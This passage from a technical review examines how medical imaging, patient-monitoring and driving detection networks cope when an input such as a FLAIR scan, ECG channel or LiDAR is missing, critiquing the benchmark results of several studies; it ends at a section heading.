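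The standard network lost 35.1 points on the whole tumour. By the split used earlier for lost images, about 2.0 of those points reflect what FLAIR adds, and the other 33.1 come from the network's dependence on it. Differences between medians are only approximate, but dependence accounts for about 94% of the loss here, compared with about 70% in the tests by Sui and colleagues.

Dropout barely reduced performance when all four scans were present. The median difference from the standard network was below 0.05 points in every region, far within the 1.5-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

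When FLAIR was missing, the three-scan network did slightly better than the dropout network, so dropout has no advantage there beyond training the network on inputs without FLAIR. The benefit of dropout is that the same network can use FLAIR when it is available. On patients with all four scans, the three-scan network scored 1.7 points lower than the dropout network on the whole tumour and 2.9 points lower on oedema.

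A hospital could instead keep both specialist networks and let software choose between them. Öchsner and colleagues object that the software might mistake a FLAIR scan ruined by movement for a usable one and send it to the standard network, though this objection does not apply when the scan is missing entirely. They expect the dropout network to handle a scan of uncertain quality better, but they tested it only with zeros in place of the scan, and they acknowledge that a degraded scan could still distort its output.

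### A learned placeholder for colorectal cancer

The MRI studies so far all replace the missing scan with zeros. A study of colorectal cancer suggests that zeros can be a poor choice even when the network was trained with missing inputs. *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI* (Hou, Moraros and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts survival from tissue samples, radiology images and clinical reports. The network turns each input into a vector and uses a learned vector in place of any missing input. It also attaches a number to each vector, 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is missing.

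The researchers removed one component at a time and measured the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner (0.5 is chance). The full model scored 0.812. The score fell to 0.711 with zeros in place of the learned vectors, to 0.768 without the 0-or-1 markers, and to 0.793 without modality dropout. The data came from 1,679 patients at four centres, but the results table names only one of the cohorts, so it is unclear how many patients these scores are based on.

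These scores cover only part of the proposed system. In the full design, cases with high uncertainty would go to a slower diffusion model that generates the missing input. The threshold would be the 95th percentile of uncertainty among complete cases, so about one complete case in twenty would also go to the diffusion model. Hou and colleagues have not yet evaluated this routing or the generated inputs. They expect the diffusion model to perform poorly when nearly all inputs are missing, and write that the system should ideally abstain then.

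### Uncertainty when the contrast scan is missing

T1CE is the scan hospitals are least likely to skip, but some patients cannot have the contrast injection it requires because of severe kidney disease or an allergy to the contrast agent. *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of imputation for these patients. A small network uses the features of T1, T2 and FLAIR to estimate the internal features that a T1CE scan would have produced, without generating the scan itself. It learns to do this from training patients whose real T1CE scans are available.

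Some of these estimates are better than others, so the system makes each one ten times with random parts of the network switched off. Where the ten results vary, the estimate is unreliable. The variance σ² sets a weight

A = 1 / (1 + exp(ασ² + β)),

with α and β learned in training, and the system multiplies the estimated features by A before combining them with the real ones. With α = 2 and β = −2, for example, an estimate with no variance gets a weight of 0.88 and one with a variance of 2 gets 0.12.

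On BraTS 2021 without T1CE, the basic network scored 80.5 on the enhancing tumour. Adding the estimated features raised the score to 84.6, and weighting them by uncertainty raised it to 87.5. Finally, adjusting a few of the network's parameters for each patient to make its predictions more decisive raised it to 88.2.

The system uses this uncertainty to discount its estimates, then gives the doctor an ordinary outline that doesn't show it. The final step may even hide uncertainty, since it pushes a voxel that the network gives a 60% probability of being tumour towards a firm yes or no without any new information about the patient.

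Nguyen and colleagues' system draws five outlines of the tumour from different random noise and averages them for the final answer. It also maps how much the outlines differ at each voxel, which a doctor could see. In their example patient, the five outlines differ only along a thin rim when all four scans are present. With T1CE alone, they differ over most of the tumour, and two of the five miss almost all of it. This is only one patient, and the researchers do not report the average difference over the test set or compare their map with other measures of uncertainty. Such a map shows where the network's output is uncertain, but not whether the missing scan is the reason, and a blurred boundary could produce similar differences.

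### Required by the model or required by the task

A scan is *required by the model* if a particular network fails without it, and *required by the task* if no network could do the job well from the remaining scans. Öchsner and colleagues' standard network required FLAIR to segment the whole tumour, but the task did not, because a network trained on the other three scans scored 93.5.

Some scans may hardly be needed. In *Brain tumor segmentation using deep learning*, Huang, Yagmurlu and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on four sets of scans and tested them on 358 patients. The network with only T1CE and FLAIR reached a median Dice of 86.7 on the enhancing tumour and 92.6 on the core, compared with 83.5 and 90.8 for the one with all four scans. These results don't show that extra scans do harm, because in cross-validation the differences between these two networks and one trained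 on T1CE alone were not statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that the four-scan network had not finished learning. The study did not score the whole tumour, where T2 and FLAIR matter most.

De Sutter and colleagues, who did include the whole tumour, trained networks of two designs on each of the 15 combinations of scans, 30 networks in all. They found that T1CE and FLAIR together matched all four scans in overall accuracy. *BrainLesion Suite* describes GlioMODA, a set of networks that accepts any combination of the four scans. A 2026 review, *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, reports that GlioMODA's tumour volumes from T1CE and FLAIR alone did not differ significantly from manual measurements. But a network built for four channels will halt if T1 is missing, even if T1 contributes little to the outline.

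The answer also depends on which part of the tumour the doctor needs. With FLAIR as its only scan, Nguyen and colleagues' system scored 90.4 on the whole tumour, well above the 76.6 it reached with the other three scans together. Huang and colleagues' FLAIR-only network scored 5.6 on the enhancing tumour, which is defined as the part that lights up after the injection and so does not light up on scans taken without it. *Asymmetric Ensemble of Asymmetric U-Net Models for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2021) reports a score of 11.2 on this region for each of T1, T2 and FLAIR. Even that small score reflects no skill at finding the region, because some tumours have no enhancing part and BraTS gives full marks for marking nothing in those cases.

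Liu and colleagues' 88.2 without T1CE is hard to reconcile with this. Three scans together may allow a better guess than one, since the enhancing part often forms a ring around dead tissue that other scans can show. But even the plain 3D U-Net in their comparison scored 78.2 with zeros in place of T1CE. Removing T1CE lowered their own system's average over the three regions by only 2.3 points, which is a small loss given that this scan defines one of the regions. They also write in one place that the competing networks trained on all four scans and in another that they trained on three. Until another group repeats the result, it is weak evidence that software can do without the injection.

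A low score without a scan does not prove that the task requires that scan. Without FLAIR, Nguyen and colleagues' system scored 76.6 on the whole tumour from T1, T1CE and T2, and the three competing methods they tested scored between 70.2 and 77.7. Öchsner and colleagues' network reached 93.5 from the same three kinds of scan. The scores are not directly comparable, because the studies used different patients and Nguyen and colleagues spread their training over 15 combinations of scans. But the gap shows that a network's score is only a lower limit on what the scans can support.

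A scan can also be useful without improving the tumour outline. De Sutter and colleagues found that scans beyond T1CE and FLAIR did not raise the networks' overall accuracy but did lower their uncertainty, measured by how much repeated predictions varied.

If FLAIR is missing and only the network requires it, the hospital can switch to a network trained without FLAIR instead of rescanning the patient. If T1CE is missing and a doctor needs to see the enhancing tumour, changing the network is unlikely to be enough. The system should then request the contrast scan or, if the patient cannot have the injection, outline the rest of the tumour and report that enhancement could not be assessed.

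## Patient monitoring: a missing channel compared with a missing stretch of signal

An electrode that falls off a patient's chest wipes out one line of the heart trace for as long as it stays off, so that input is absent. A patient who turns over in bed may spoil only a few seconds of the same line, which leaves the input degraded. Patient monitoring allows a direct comparison of the two faults because both occur in the same equipment. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed data from the same recordings in both ways and measured how much worse six networks performed.

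### Two ways to remove half the data

The benchmark covers nine public datasets with more than 125,000 samples, including intensive care records, heart traces (ECGs), sleep recordings and signals from wearable sensors. Each sample is a grid of 2 to 78 channels and 48 to 3,000 time steps. A channel is one stream of numbers, such as one ECG lead or one axis of an accelerometer.

The software imitates absent inputs by dropping each channel independently with a probability of 20% or 50%, but it always keeps at least one. It imitates degraded inputs by blanking blocks of time in each channel separately until the blocks cover about 20% or 50% of the recording. Each block lasts 5–10% of the recording, which is three to five hours in the intensive care data and 1.5 to 3 seconds in the sleep data.

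At the 50% setting, both procedures remove about half the numbers in the grid, so comparing them tests the effect of how the gaps are arranged rather than how much data is missing. The exception is WESAD, a stress dataset with only two channels. The software always keeps at least one channel, so it drops only 37.5% of WESAD's channels on average.

There were 810 runs, one for each combination of six networks, nine datasets, five conditions (complete data plus two rates of each fault) and three random seeds. Five of the networks were trained on data with the same kind and rate of gaps as in the test. The sixth, Maestro, was trained with modality dropout instead, which dropped channels with a probability that rose from 0 to 40% but never blanked blocks of time.

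### Ranking patients and making decisions

Zheng and colleagues report two scores, both from 0 to 1. AUROC measures how well a network ranks the cases, while F1 measures the decisions it makes:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of true positives (correct alarms), FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. For tasks with several classes, the researchers average each score over the classes.

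A missing input can lower F1 without changing AUROC. Suppose a network gives scores of 0.9 and 0.8 to two patients who later die, and 0.4 and 0.3 to two who survive. It predicts death for scores above 0.5, so AUROC and F1 are both 1. If a missing channel halves every score, the patients stay in the same order and AUROC is still 1. But every score is now below 0.5, so the network misses both deaths and F1 falls to 0.

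A low F1 can also overstate how well a model predicts. In Challenge-2012, a set of intensive care records, 13.9% of patients died, so a program that predicts death for everyone would have an F1 of 2 × 0.139 / (2 × 0.139 + 0.861) = 0.244.

### What the networks lost

The table shows results for three datasets. PPG-DaLiA has nine channels from chest and wrist sensors, which a network uses to identify what the wearer is doing. Challenge-2012 has 42 clinical variables, recorded in hourly slots over 48 hours, for predicting death in hospital. Sleep-EDF has five channels for identifying the sleep stage in each 30-second stretch.

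| Network and dataset | Score | Complete data | Half the channels dropped | Half of each channel blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-MoE, PPG-DaLiA | F1 | 0.631 | 0.479 | 0.555 |
| FuseMoE, Challenge-2012 | AUROC | 0.806 | 0.616 | 0.793 |
| FuseMoE, Challenge-2012 | F1 | 0.423 | 0.257 | 0.413 |
| ShaSpec, Sleep-EDF | F1 | 0.763 | 0.663 | 0.740 |
| Maestro, Sleep-EDF | F1 | 0.698 | 0.523 | 0.443 |
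| Maestro, Sleep-EDF | AUROC | 0.971 | 0.889 | 0.893 |

The difference was largest for FuseMoE. Blanking half the hours in each patient's record barely affected it, but dropping half the variables brought its F1 close to 0.244, the score of a program that always predicts death. Maestro's F1 on Sleep-EDF fell more with blanked blocks of signal than with dropped channels, although its AUROC was almost the same in both cases.

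In the published averages for the 50% setting, AUROC was lower with dropped channels than with missing stretches of signal in 41 of the 54 pairings of network and dataset. F1 was lower with dropped channels in 25 of the 54. Missing channels therefore usually did more damage to the ranking of cases, but each fault was worse for the decisions about equally often. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds.

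### Channel count and sequence length

Zheng and colleagues conclude that dropped channels do more harm in datasets with many channels and short sequences, and that long sequences are also vulnerable to gaps in time. The intensive care data fit the first conclusion. On both Challenge-2012 and MIMIC-IV, which has 30 hourly variables, all six networks had a lower AUROC with half the channels dropped than with half the hours blanked.

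The researchers point out that a single block covers only a few hours of a 48-hour record. But at the 50% setting the blocks together cover half the record, so the shortness of each block cannot be the whole explanation. It probably matters more that many vital signs change slowly. A blood pressure reading at noon gives a fair idea of the pressure at two o'clock, but may indicate little about creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. If the creatinine channel is missing, the network has no earlier or later creatinine value to estimate from.

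The effect of losing channels depends on what they measure as well as how many there are. The twelve leads of a standard ECG record the same heart from different angles, and six of them, the limb leads, can be calculated from one another. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. On PTB-XL, a large ECG dataset, ShaSpec's AUROC fell only from 0.865 to 0.846 when half the leads were dropped.

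The five channels of Sleep-EDF overlap much less. Two record brain activity, the main evidence for telling most sleep stages apart, and the others record eye movements, chin muscle tone and breathing. When half the channels are dropped at random, both brain channels are missing in about 24% of cases.

Sleep-EDF also has the longest sequences in the benchmark, at 3,000 steps, yet five of the six networks lost more F1 there from dropped channels than from blanked blocks. Sequence length is therefore unlikely to explain why Maestro, the sixth, lost more from blanked blocks. A simpler explanation is that Maestro was the only network not trained on gaps in time. Its F1 was lower with blanked blocks than with dropped channels on seven of the nine datasets, all but the two from intensive care. On PPG-DaLiA, its F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.467 when half of each channel was blanked.

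Maestro also has a reserved symbol for a missing channel, which it can learn to recognise. If only a stretch of a channel is blanked, the network probably receives an ordinary symbol for an average signal instead.

### Routing and averaging

Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro are mixtures of experts, which are networks with several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each piece of input. When inputs are missing, Flex-MoE's router selects the expert based on which inputs are present. If it treats each of PPG-DaLiA's nine channels as a separate input, there are 511 possible combinations (2⁹ − 1). Dropping a channel changes the combination and can send the case to a different expert, but blanking a block of signal doesn't affect the choice of expert because every channel still counts as present.

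Zheng and colleagues suggest that when the input is incomplete, the routing pushes the network towards the most common class. This would explain why, with half the channels dropped, Flex-MoE's F1 on PPG-DaLiA fell by 0.152 while its AUROC fell by only 0.054. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they do not report which experts the router chose or which classes the network predicted.

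CLIMB, by contrast, processes each channel on its own, turns it into a vector h, and averages the results:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + ... + h_C) / C.

If one of twelve ECG leads is missing, only that lead's vector changes, and it makes up one twelfth of the average. On Chapman-Shaoxing, another ECG dataset, dropping half the leads lowered CLIMB's AUROC from 0.786 to 0.772 and FuseMoE's from 0.669 to 0.580.

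The researchers conclude from such results that channel-independent networks (CLIMB and a larger one called MIRA) are the most stable when channels are missing. Their own averages only partly support this. At the 50% setting, ShaSpec, which learns some features common to all channels and others specific to each, lost less AUROC than the two channel-independent networks on eight of the nine datasets. On Challenge-2012, though, ShaSpec had little AUROC to lose, because all three of its runs on complete data already predicted the same outcome for every patient.

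The paper also concludes that a network's design predicts its robustness better than its size does. Its main example is FuseMoE, which the text describes as among the most vulnerable networks despite having about 256 million parameters (adjustable numbers). But the paper's table of models gives FuseMoE about 5 million. If the table is right, the largest network is MIRA, with about 30 million, and it is one of the more robust.

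### Why dropout protects only against what it has practised

Let p(S) be how often modality dropout leaves a particular set S of channels in place. Training then minimises

average loss = Σ p(S) × loss(S),

summed over all the sets. A set that never comes up has p(S) = 0, so the network can do arbitrarily badly on it at no cost. The tumour network that Eijgelaar and colleagues never trained without its contrast scan is a case of this. A rare set has some influence, but little.

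If training drops each of five channels with a probability of 20%, only 0.7% of the training cases have one channel left or none. If channels go missing at a rate of 50% in use, that share rises to 19%, so the network often has to handle cases that were rare in its training.

Zheng and colleagues cite Maestro's results on PPG-DaLiA as evidence of such a limit. Maestro was trained with at most 40% of channels dropped. With half of them dropped, its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.864, the largest decline of the six networks. They recommend setting the training maximum to cover the highest rate of missing channels that a network is likely to meet.

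That is sensible advice, but the result is weak evidence for a sharp limit at 40%. The maximum is a probability for each channel, so some training cases lose far more than 40% of their channels. With nine channels and a rate of 40%, five or more go missing in 27% of cases, compared with 50% of cases at a rate of 50%. Maestro also had the largest drop in F1, from 0.762 to 0.675, at the 20% setting, which was well within its training range. The benchmark does not include a clean test, which would train the same network several times with different maximum rates.

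### Imputation helps with gaps but not with missing leads

Zheng and colleagues also tried imputation on PTB-XL. They trained a diffusion model to fill in the blanked parts of each lead, then trained and tested three of the networks on the completed recordings. The table compares AUROC with and without imputation at the 50% setting.

| Network | Blanked blocks, zeros | Blanked blocks, imputed | Dropped leads, zeros | Dropped leads, imputed |
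|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-MoE | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.707 | 0.678 |
| CLIMB | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| ShaSpec | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.825 |

Imputing the missing blocks helped Flex-MoE most, raising its AUROC by 0.038. Its AUROC on complete recordings was 0.772, so imputation recovered somewhat more than half of the AUROC lost to the gaps. ShaSpec gained almost nothing, but it had lost only 0.007.

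When whole leads were missing, imputation lowered the average AUROC of all three networks at both the 20% and 50% settings. Flex-MoE's F1 at the 50% setting fell from 0.461 to 0.341.

The difference makes sense because the diffusion model fills in each lead without looking at the other eleven. A blanked block in these recordings lasts half a second to a second, or roughly one heartbeat, and the same lead usually shows similar beats before and after it, so the model can base its estimate on the patient's own heart. When the whole lead is missing, the model has nothing to work from, and it generates a heartbeat that may look realistic but has no connection with the patient.

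Neither zeros nor an invented heartbeat carries any information, but zeros are the same every time, so a network trained on them can learn to disregard the lead. An invented heartbeat varies from patient to patient, as a real one does, so the network has no obvious sign that it should ignore it.

The experiment does not rule out imputing a missing lead successfully. Any two limb leads determine the other four by simple arithmetic, and when half of all leads are dropped at random, at least two limb leads remain in 89% of recordings. In those recordings, an imputer that used the remaining leads could restore every missing limb lead almost exactly. This would not work for a sensor whose signal can't be calculated from the others.

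### What the benchmark leaves out

Dropping a channel in these tests often removes only part of a modality. An ECG lead is one view of a signal that the other leads also record. In CirCor, a heart-sound dataset, 64 of the 78 channels are frequency bands of a single recording, so dropping one removes only that band. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the removal of whole sources for later work.

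Real faults also disable several channels at once. The wristband in PPG-DaLiA supplies six of the nine channels, and all six stop when its battery runs out. When the software drops each channel independently with a 50% chance, all six go missing together in only about 1.6% of cases. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how models handle the loss of a whole device.

Five of the networks had already trained on gaps of the same kind and rate as those in the tests, so their drops in performance mainly show how well a prepared network copes. A network trained only on complete records could do much worse, as the standard tumour network did when Öchsner and colleagues tested it without its FLAIR scan, which had always been present in training. Maestro's results with blanked blocks are the benchmark's closest test of an unfamiliar fault.

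The test also doesn't cover detecting that data is missing. The software that removes the data records what it removed in a mask, and each network's code uses that mask to blank the values or to make attention skip them. On a ward, a loose electrode may produce a flat line or plain noise, and something has to recognise the fault before a mask can be made.

### Elaborate methods against a simple baseline

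Differences between networks in a benchmark may also reflect how well each was tuned. Zheng and colleagues used the settings recommended by each network's developers. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 published methods and searched for good settings for each one. They then compared the methods with SimBaMM, a deliberately plain design, on nine datasets.

SimBaMM turns each input into vectors with a separate encoder, then combines the vectors with a transformer. If an input is missing, a mask makes the transformer's attention skip it. SimBaMM uses no imputation and no special training objective for missing inputs.

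The researchers compared SimBaMM with three methods designed for missing inputs: IMDer, which generates the missing features by diffusion; MMP, which estimates them from the inputs that are present; and ShaSpec, which also appears in MuteBench. The test used 10,345 intensive care cases with laboratory results, a chest X-ray and an ECG. A missing rate of 15%, for example, meant that 15% of cases lacked one of the three inputs and another 15% lacked two. None of the three methods reliably beat SimBaMM as the missing rate rose.

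However, this dataset is a weak test of how methods handle missing inputs. Used alone, the X-ray gave an AUROC of 0.645, the laboratory results 0.560, and the ECG 0.496, which is no better than chance. A method could lose the ECG in every case and perform almost as well, so only cases without the X-ray could show clear differences between methods.

The UK Biobank, a long-term health study, provides a broader check because many of its participants actually lack some types of data. Rheude and colleagues used 23 types of data on 488,131 participants to predict death within ten years. SimBaMM reached an AUROC of 0.796, and the three specialised methods scored between 0.797 and 0.798. These differences are smaller than the variation between test folds. All four methods scored higher than the best result from a single type of data, which was 0.756 using health records.

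The extra components can make training much slower. On the intensive care data, one pass through the training set took 203 seconds with IMDer and about 15 with SimBaMM. IMDer's public instructions also call for starting with a network trained on complete data, which may not be possible for a hospital whose records have always had gaps.

The comparison may somewhat favour SimBaMM, because the researchers gave it 500 tuning runs and each rival 100, starting from settings that had worked well for SimBaMM. They acknowledge this possible bias, and they do not claim that elaborate methods are never useful. But a developer who proposes an elaborate method for missing inputs should first show that it beats a well-tuned network that skips them.

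## Driving systems that lose their LiDAR or cameras

MuteBench dropped channels independently, so it rarely removed a whole device. In a car, a damaged LiDAR or a broken connection stops every measurement from that sensor at once, and driving researchers have tested this kind of loss directly. Their usual task is 3D object detection, in which software receives camera pictures and LiDAR measurements and returns a list of boxes, each with an object type, position, size and heading.

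### How a detector combines the two sensors

A LiDAR times the echoes of its laser pulses. If an echo returns after t seconds, the reflecting surface is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The echoes form a point cloud, a set of 3D positions with no colour and wide gaps between distant points. A camera records colour and texture in detail but does not measure distance. In its image, a 1.5-metre-tall car at 25 metres appears as tall as a 3-metre-tall lorry at 50 metres.

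*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to combine LiDAR and camera data. In early fusion, the software projects each LiDAR point onto the photo, reads the image features at that pixel and attaches them to the point. In deep fusion, each sensor has its own network, and the detector combines their features, often on a grid of the ground around the car, seen from above (a bird's-eye view). Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their lists of boxes.

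Early fusion has an obvious weakness, because without LiDAR points the software has nothing to attach the image features to. Some deep-fusion detectors have a similar problem. TransFusion, a well-known example, works roughly as follows:

1. A network turns the LiDAR points into features on the bird's-eye grid.
2. It scores each cell by how likely it is to contain the centre of an object.
3. The highest-scoring cells become candidate positions.
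4. For each candidate, the detector looks up the matching part of the camera pictures and uses it to refine the box and its label.

If the LiDAR sends nothing, the scores in step 2 contain no evidence of any object, and step 4 has no real candidate to refine. A lorry may be plainly visible in the camera image, but no step starts from that image. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* for why such detectors, which use images only as an auxiliary input, fail.

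### Two scores for detection

Most of the results below come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a LiDAR. It has ten object classes, including cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues, 2023) describes its two main scores.

One metric is *mean average precision* (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence required to report a box usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. In nuScenes, a box matches an object if their centres are close enough on the ground plane. mAP averages the results over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres)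 and ten object classes.

The second is the *nuScenes Detection Score* (NDS), which also covers the quality of the matched boxes:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))] / 10,

where the sum runs over five average errors e, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked). A detector with an mAP of 0.60 and an error of 0.3 on all five would get (3.0 + 3.5) / 10 = 0.65. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100.

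### No LiDAR points, no objects

Yu and colleagues tested three fusion detectors and one LiDAR-only detector on nuScenes. They narrowed the LiDAR's field of view and finally removed all its points, but left the camera images intact. The table shows mAP.

| Detector | Sensors | Full LiDAR | Front 180° | Front 120° | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 0 |
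| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0 |

Without LiDAR, the fusion detectors found no objects, just like the detector that used only LiDAR. The results were the same on a second dataset, Waymo. DETR3D, a detector that uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on nuScenes, so the camera images contained enough information to find many of the objects. Even with half the LiDAR's view left, all three fusion detectors scored below DETR3D.

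A missing LiDAR could cause a particularly dangerous silent failure if the model outputs an empty list of objects, because that is also the correct output for an empty road. Unless other software checks the sensor, the car's path-planning software cannot distinguish a missing LiDAR from an empty road.

Of the 66.9 points that TransFusion lost, about 32 reflect what LiDAR adds beyond the camera-only detector DETR3D, and about 35 come from TransFusion's dependence on LiDAR. This split, which follows the method in earlier sections, is rough because DETR3D and TransFusion have different designs.

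The fusion detectors also made little use of the camera images when the LiDAR failed only on particular objects. On a rainy day, a black car may reflect too little light for the LiDAR to register, while the white car beside it still shows up. To simulate this, Yu and colleagues removed each object's LiDAR points with a probability of 50%. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, although the camera images still showed all of those objects.

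Further training on simulated sensor faults of every kind in the benchmark did not help MVX-Net handle LiDAR faults either. Its average mAP under LiDAR faults fell slightly, from 26.4 to 24.6, although under camera faults it rose from 44.3 to 49.1. In the tumour and social-media studies, training on incomplete cases had recovered most of the lost performance. But MVX-Net attaches image features to LiDAR points, so when the points are missing it cannot use the image to place a bounding box, and further training doesn't change that.

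### From 32 laser layers to one

A car's LiDAR scans in horizontal layers, and cheaper models have fewer of them. Kårefjärds and colleagues kept 32, 16, 4 or 1 of the layers in nuScenes, so the input ranged from a complete point cloud to almost none. The table again shows mAP.

| Detector | Sensors | 32 layers | 16 layers | 4 layers | 1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Both | 54.0 | 47.5 | 42.1 | 15.2 |
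| TransFusion | Both | 59.0 | 42.4 | 27.1 | 2.2 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 39.7 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| FCOS3D | Cameras | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

TransFusion was the best detector with all 32 LiDAR layers, but with 4 layers it did worse than FCOS3D, which uses only cameras. BEVFusion, which computes camera features on the bird's-eye grid separately from the LiDAR features, fell below FCOS3D only when a single layer was left. Once either detector does worse than FCOS3D, a car would detect more objects by switching to FCOS3D, even though its LiDAR still partly works.

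As in MuteBench, the pattern of missing data mattered as well as the amount. Removing 16 of the 32 LiDAR layers lowered TransFusion's mAP by 28.1%, whereas removing half the points at random lowered it by 8.7%. Random removal usually leaves some points on each object, but removing whole layers widens the vertical gaps, so a distant pedestrian may fall between two layers.

CLOCs, the late-fusion detector in the 2023 tests, did not withstand the loss of LiDAR data, although late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and Yu and colleagues count resistance to the loss of one sensor among its benefits. On another dataset, KITTI, the CLOCs score for boxes drawn on the picture fell from 81.6 with 64 LiDAR layers to 12.0 with one, while a camera-only detector scored 52.8. CLOCs scores candidates by combining evidence from both detectors. Late fusion can survive the loss of a sensor only if the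 merging step accepts a box that one detector found alone.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors no longer drop to zero. Sadeghian and colleagues report that BEVFusion reached an mAP of 12.4 with no LiDAR, and that their own detector, ReliFusion, reached 24.6. ReliFusion estimates how reliable each sensor is and weights its features accordingly. During training, it learns to place matching LiDAR and camera data close together in a shared space and to push corrupted pairs apart. From each sensor's position in that space, it computes a reliability score between 0 and 1. The fused features are

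C_L × attention(camera queries, LiDAR content) + C_C × attention(LiDAR queries, camera content),

where C_L and C_C are the two reliability scores. When the LiDAR fails, C_L should fall and leave the second term to do the work. But the second term still depends on the LiDAR, because its queries, which determine where to look in the camera features, come from LiDAR features. If those features are all zero, every part of the camera view gets the same attention score, and each query returns the same average of the whole view. A real network may have other parts that soften this effect, but it could be one reason why ReliFusion still loses almost two thirds of its mAP.

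Most of ReliFusion's improvement with no LiDAR came from the module that combines the six camera views and earlier frames. The detector scored 5.1 without its three special modules and 17.2 with this one added. Adding two-way attention raised the result to 20.4, and adding reliability scores raised it to 24.6. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) is less certain, since the paper gives 28.7 in one table and 39.7 in another for what appears to be the same test.

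Yu and colleagues proposed that a fusion detector should never do worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor. ReliFusion does not meet this standard when LiDAR fails. Sadeghian and colleagues' own comparison lists DETR3D, a camera-only detector, at 34.9, so a car that switched to it would score about ten points higher than one that kept using ReliFusion.

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, change the step that failed in TransFusion. Their detector computes one map of likely object positions from the cameras and another from the LiDAR, then adds them:

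combined map = β_C × camera map + β_L × LiDAR map.

MambaFusion can propose a candidate object from a camera image alone, and it was also trained with modality dropout at a rate of 15%. Its mAP was 74.9 with both sensors, about 50 without LiDAR (67.3% of the full score), and about 64 without cameras (85.2%).

| Detector | mAP with both sensors | mAP without LiDAR | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0 | 0% |
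| BEVFusion | 67.9 | 12.4 | 18% |
| ReliFusion | 70.6 | 24.6 | 35% |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | about 50 | 67% |

An mAP of 50 without LiDAR would exceed the 41.7 that Narayanan and colleagues list for BEVFormer, a camera-only detector whose image encoder they adapted. By that comparison, MambaFusion meets the standard that ReliFusion misses. But they did not train a camera-only version of MambaFusion, which would be the proper comparison. They attribute the result to dropout, but none of their component tests removes dropout, so the camera map or another part of the design may explain part of it.

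Another of their results suggests that losing part of the LiDAR's view can be worse than losing all of it. When a standard set of simulated faults removed part of the field of view, MambaFusion scored 46.0, a few points below its score with no LiDAR. The detector was trained with empty LiDAR inputs but perhaps not with partial ones, much as Maestro was trained only on missing channels.

The MambaFusion figures need independent confirmation. MambaFusion reports an NDS of 77.2 on the nuScenes test set, but the NDS formula gives about 76.2 from its reported mAP and five error metrics. The lower score would put it behind MV2DFusion, which it reports outperforming and which scores 76.7.

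### Why losing the LiDAR costs more

Narayanan and colleagues explain the difference by what each sensor provides. Cameras help to recognise objects and place them roughly, while LiDAR supplies the geometry for placing them exactly. A simplified camera model shows how much this matters. An object of height H at distance d appears in the picture with height

h = fH / d,

where f depends on the lens. To recover d from h, the software has to assume a value for H. Suppose it assumes that a car is 1.5 metres tall when it is really 1.65 metres. A car at 50 metres then seems to be at 45.5 metres. The error of 4.5 metres exceeds even the loosest nuScenes limit, so the benchmark counts both a missed car and a false detection, although the software recognised the car. At 20 metres, the same mistake puts the car 1.8 metres off, which passes two of the four limits. Real detectors also use other clues,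 such as overlapping camera views and earlier frames, but a LiDAR measures the distance directly.

The mAP score also understates the effect of losing cameras. The ten nuScenes classes do not include traffic lights or road signs, so a car could keep 85% of its mAP without cameras and still drive through a red light because LiDAR cannot tell red from green.

A small drop in accuracy when cameras are removed can also mean that the detector hardly used them. TransFusion's mAP fell only from 66.9 to 64.4 when Yu and colleagues removed five of the six cameras. They suggest the drop was small because the cameras had added only 1.5 points to its NDS. MVX-Net, which relied more on the cameras, fell from 61.0 to 17.5 in the same test, far below the 56.8 that CenterPoint scored with LiDAR alone.

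### "Functional" does not mean safe

Narayanan and colleagues write that MambaFusion without LiDAR "remains functional, preserving essential safety margins". The detector still finds many objects, so it remains functional in a limited sense. However, the experiment did not measure safety margins. The detector processed recorded scenes and did not control a car, so the test could not show whether a car would have braked in time.

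An average also hides which objects the detector missed. The detector could lose a third of its mAP by missing distant traffic cones or pedestrians directly ahead, and the paper breaks down its results by class only for the case with both sensors working. The position limits are also loose for driving. A box 3.5 metres to one side of a cyclist counts as correct under the 4-metre limit, but it could put the cyclist in the next lane. Judging safety would require testing particular situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a given distance and speed, against a stated acceptable failure rate.

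### What the vehicle does after a sensor fails

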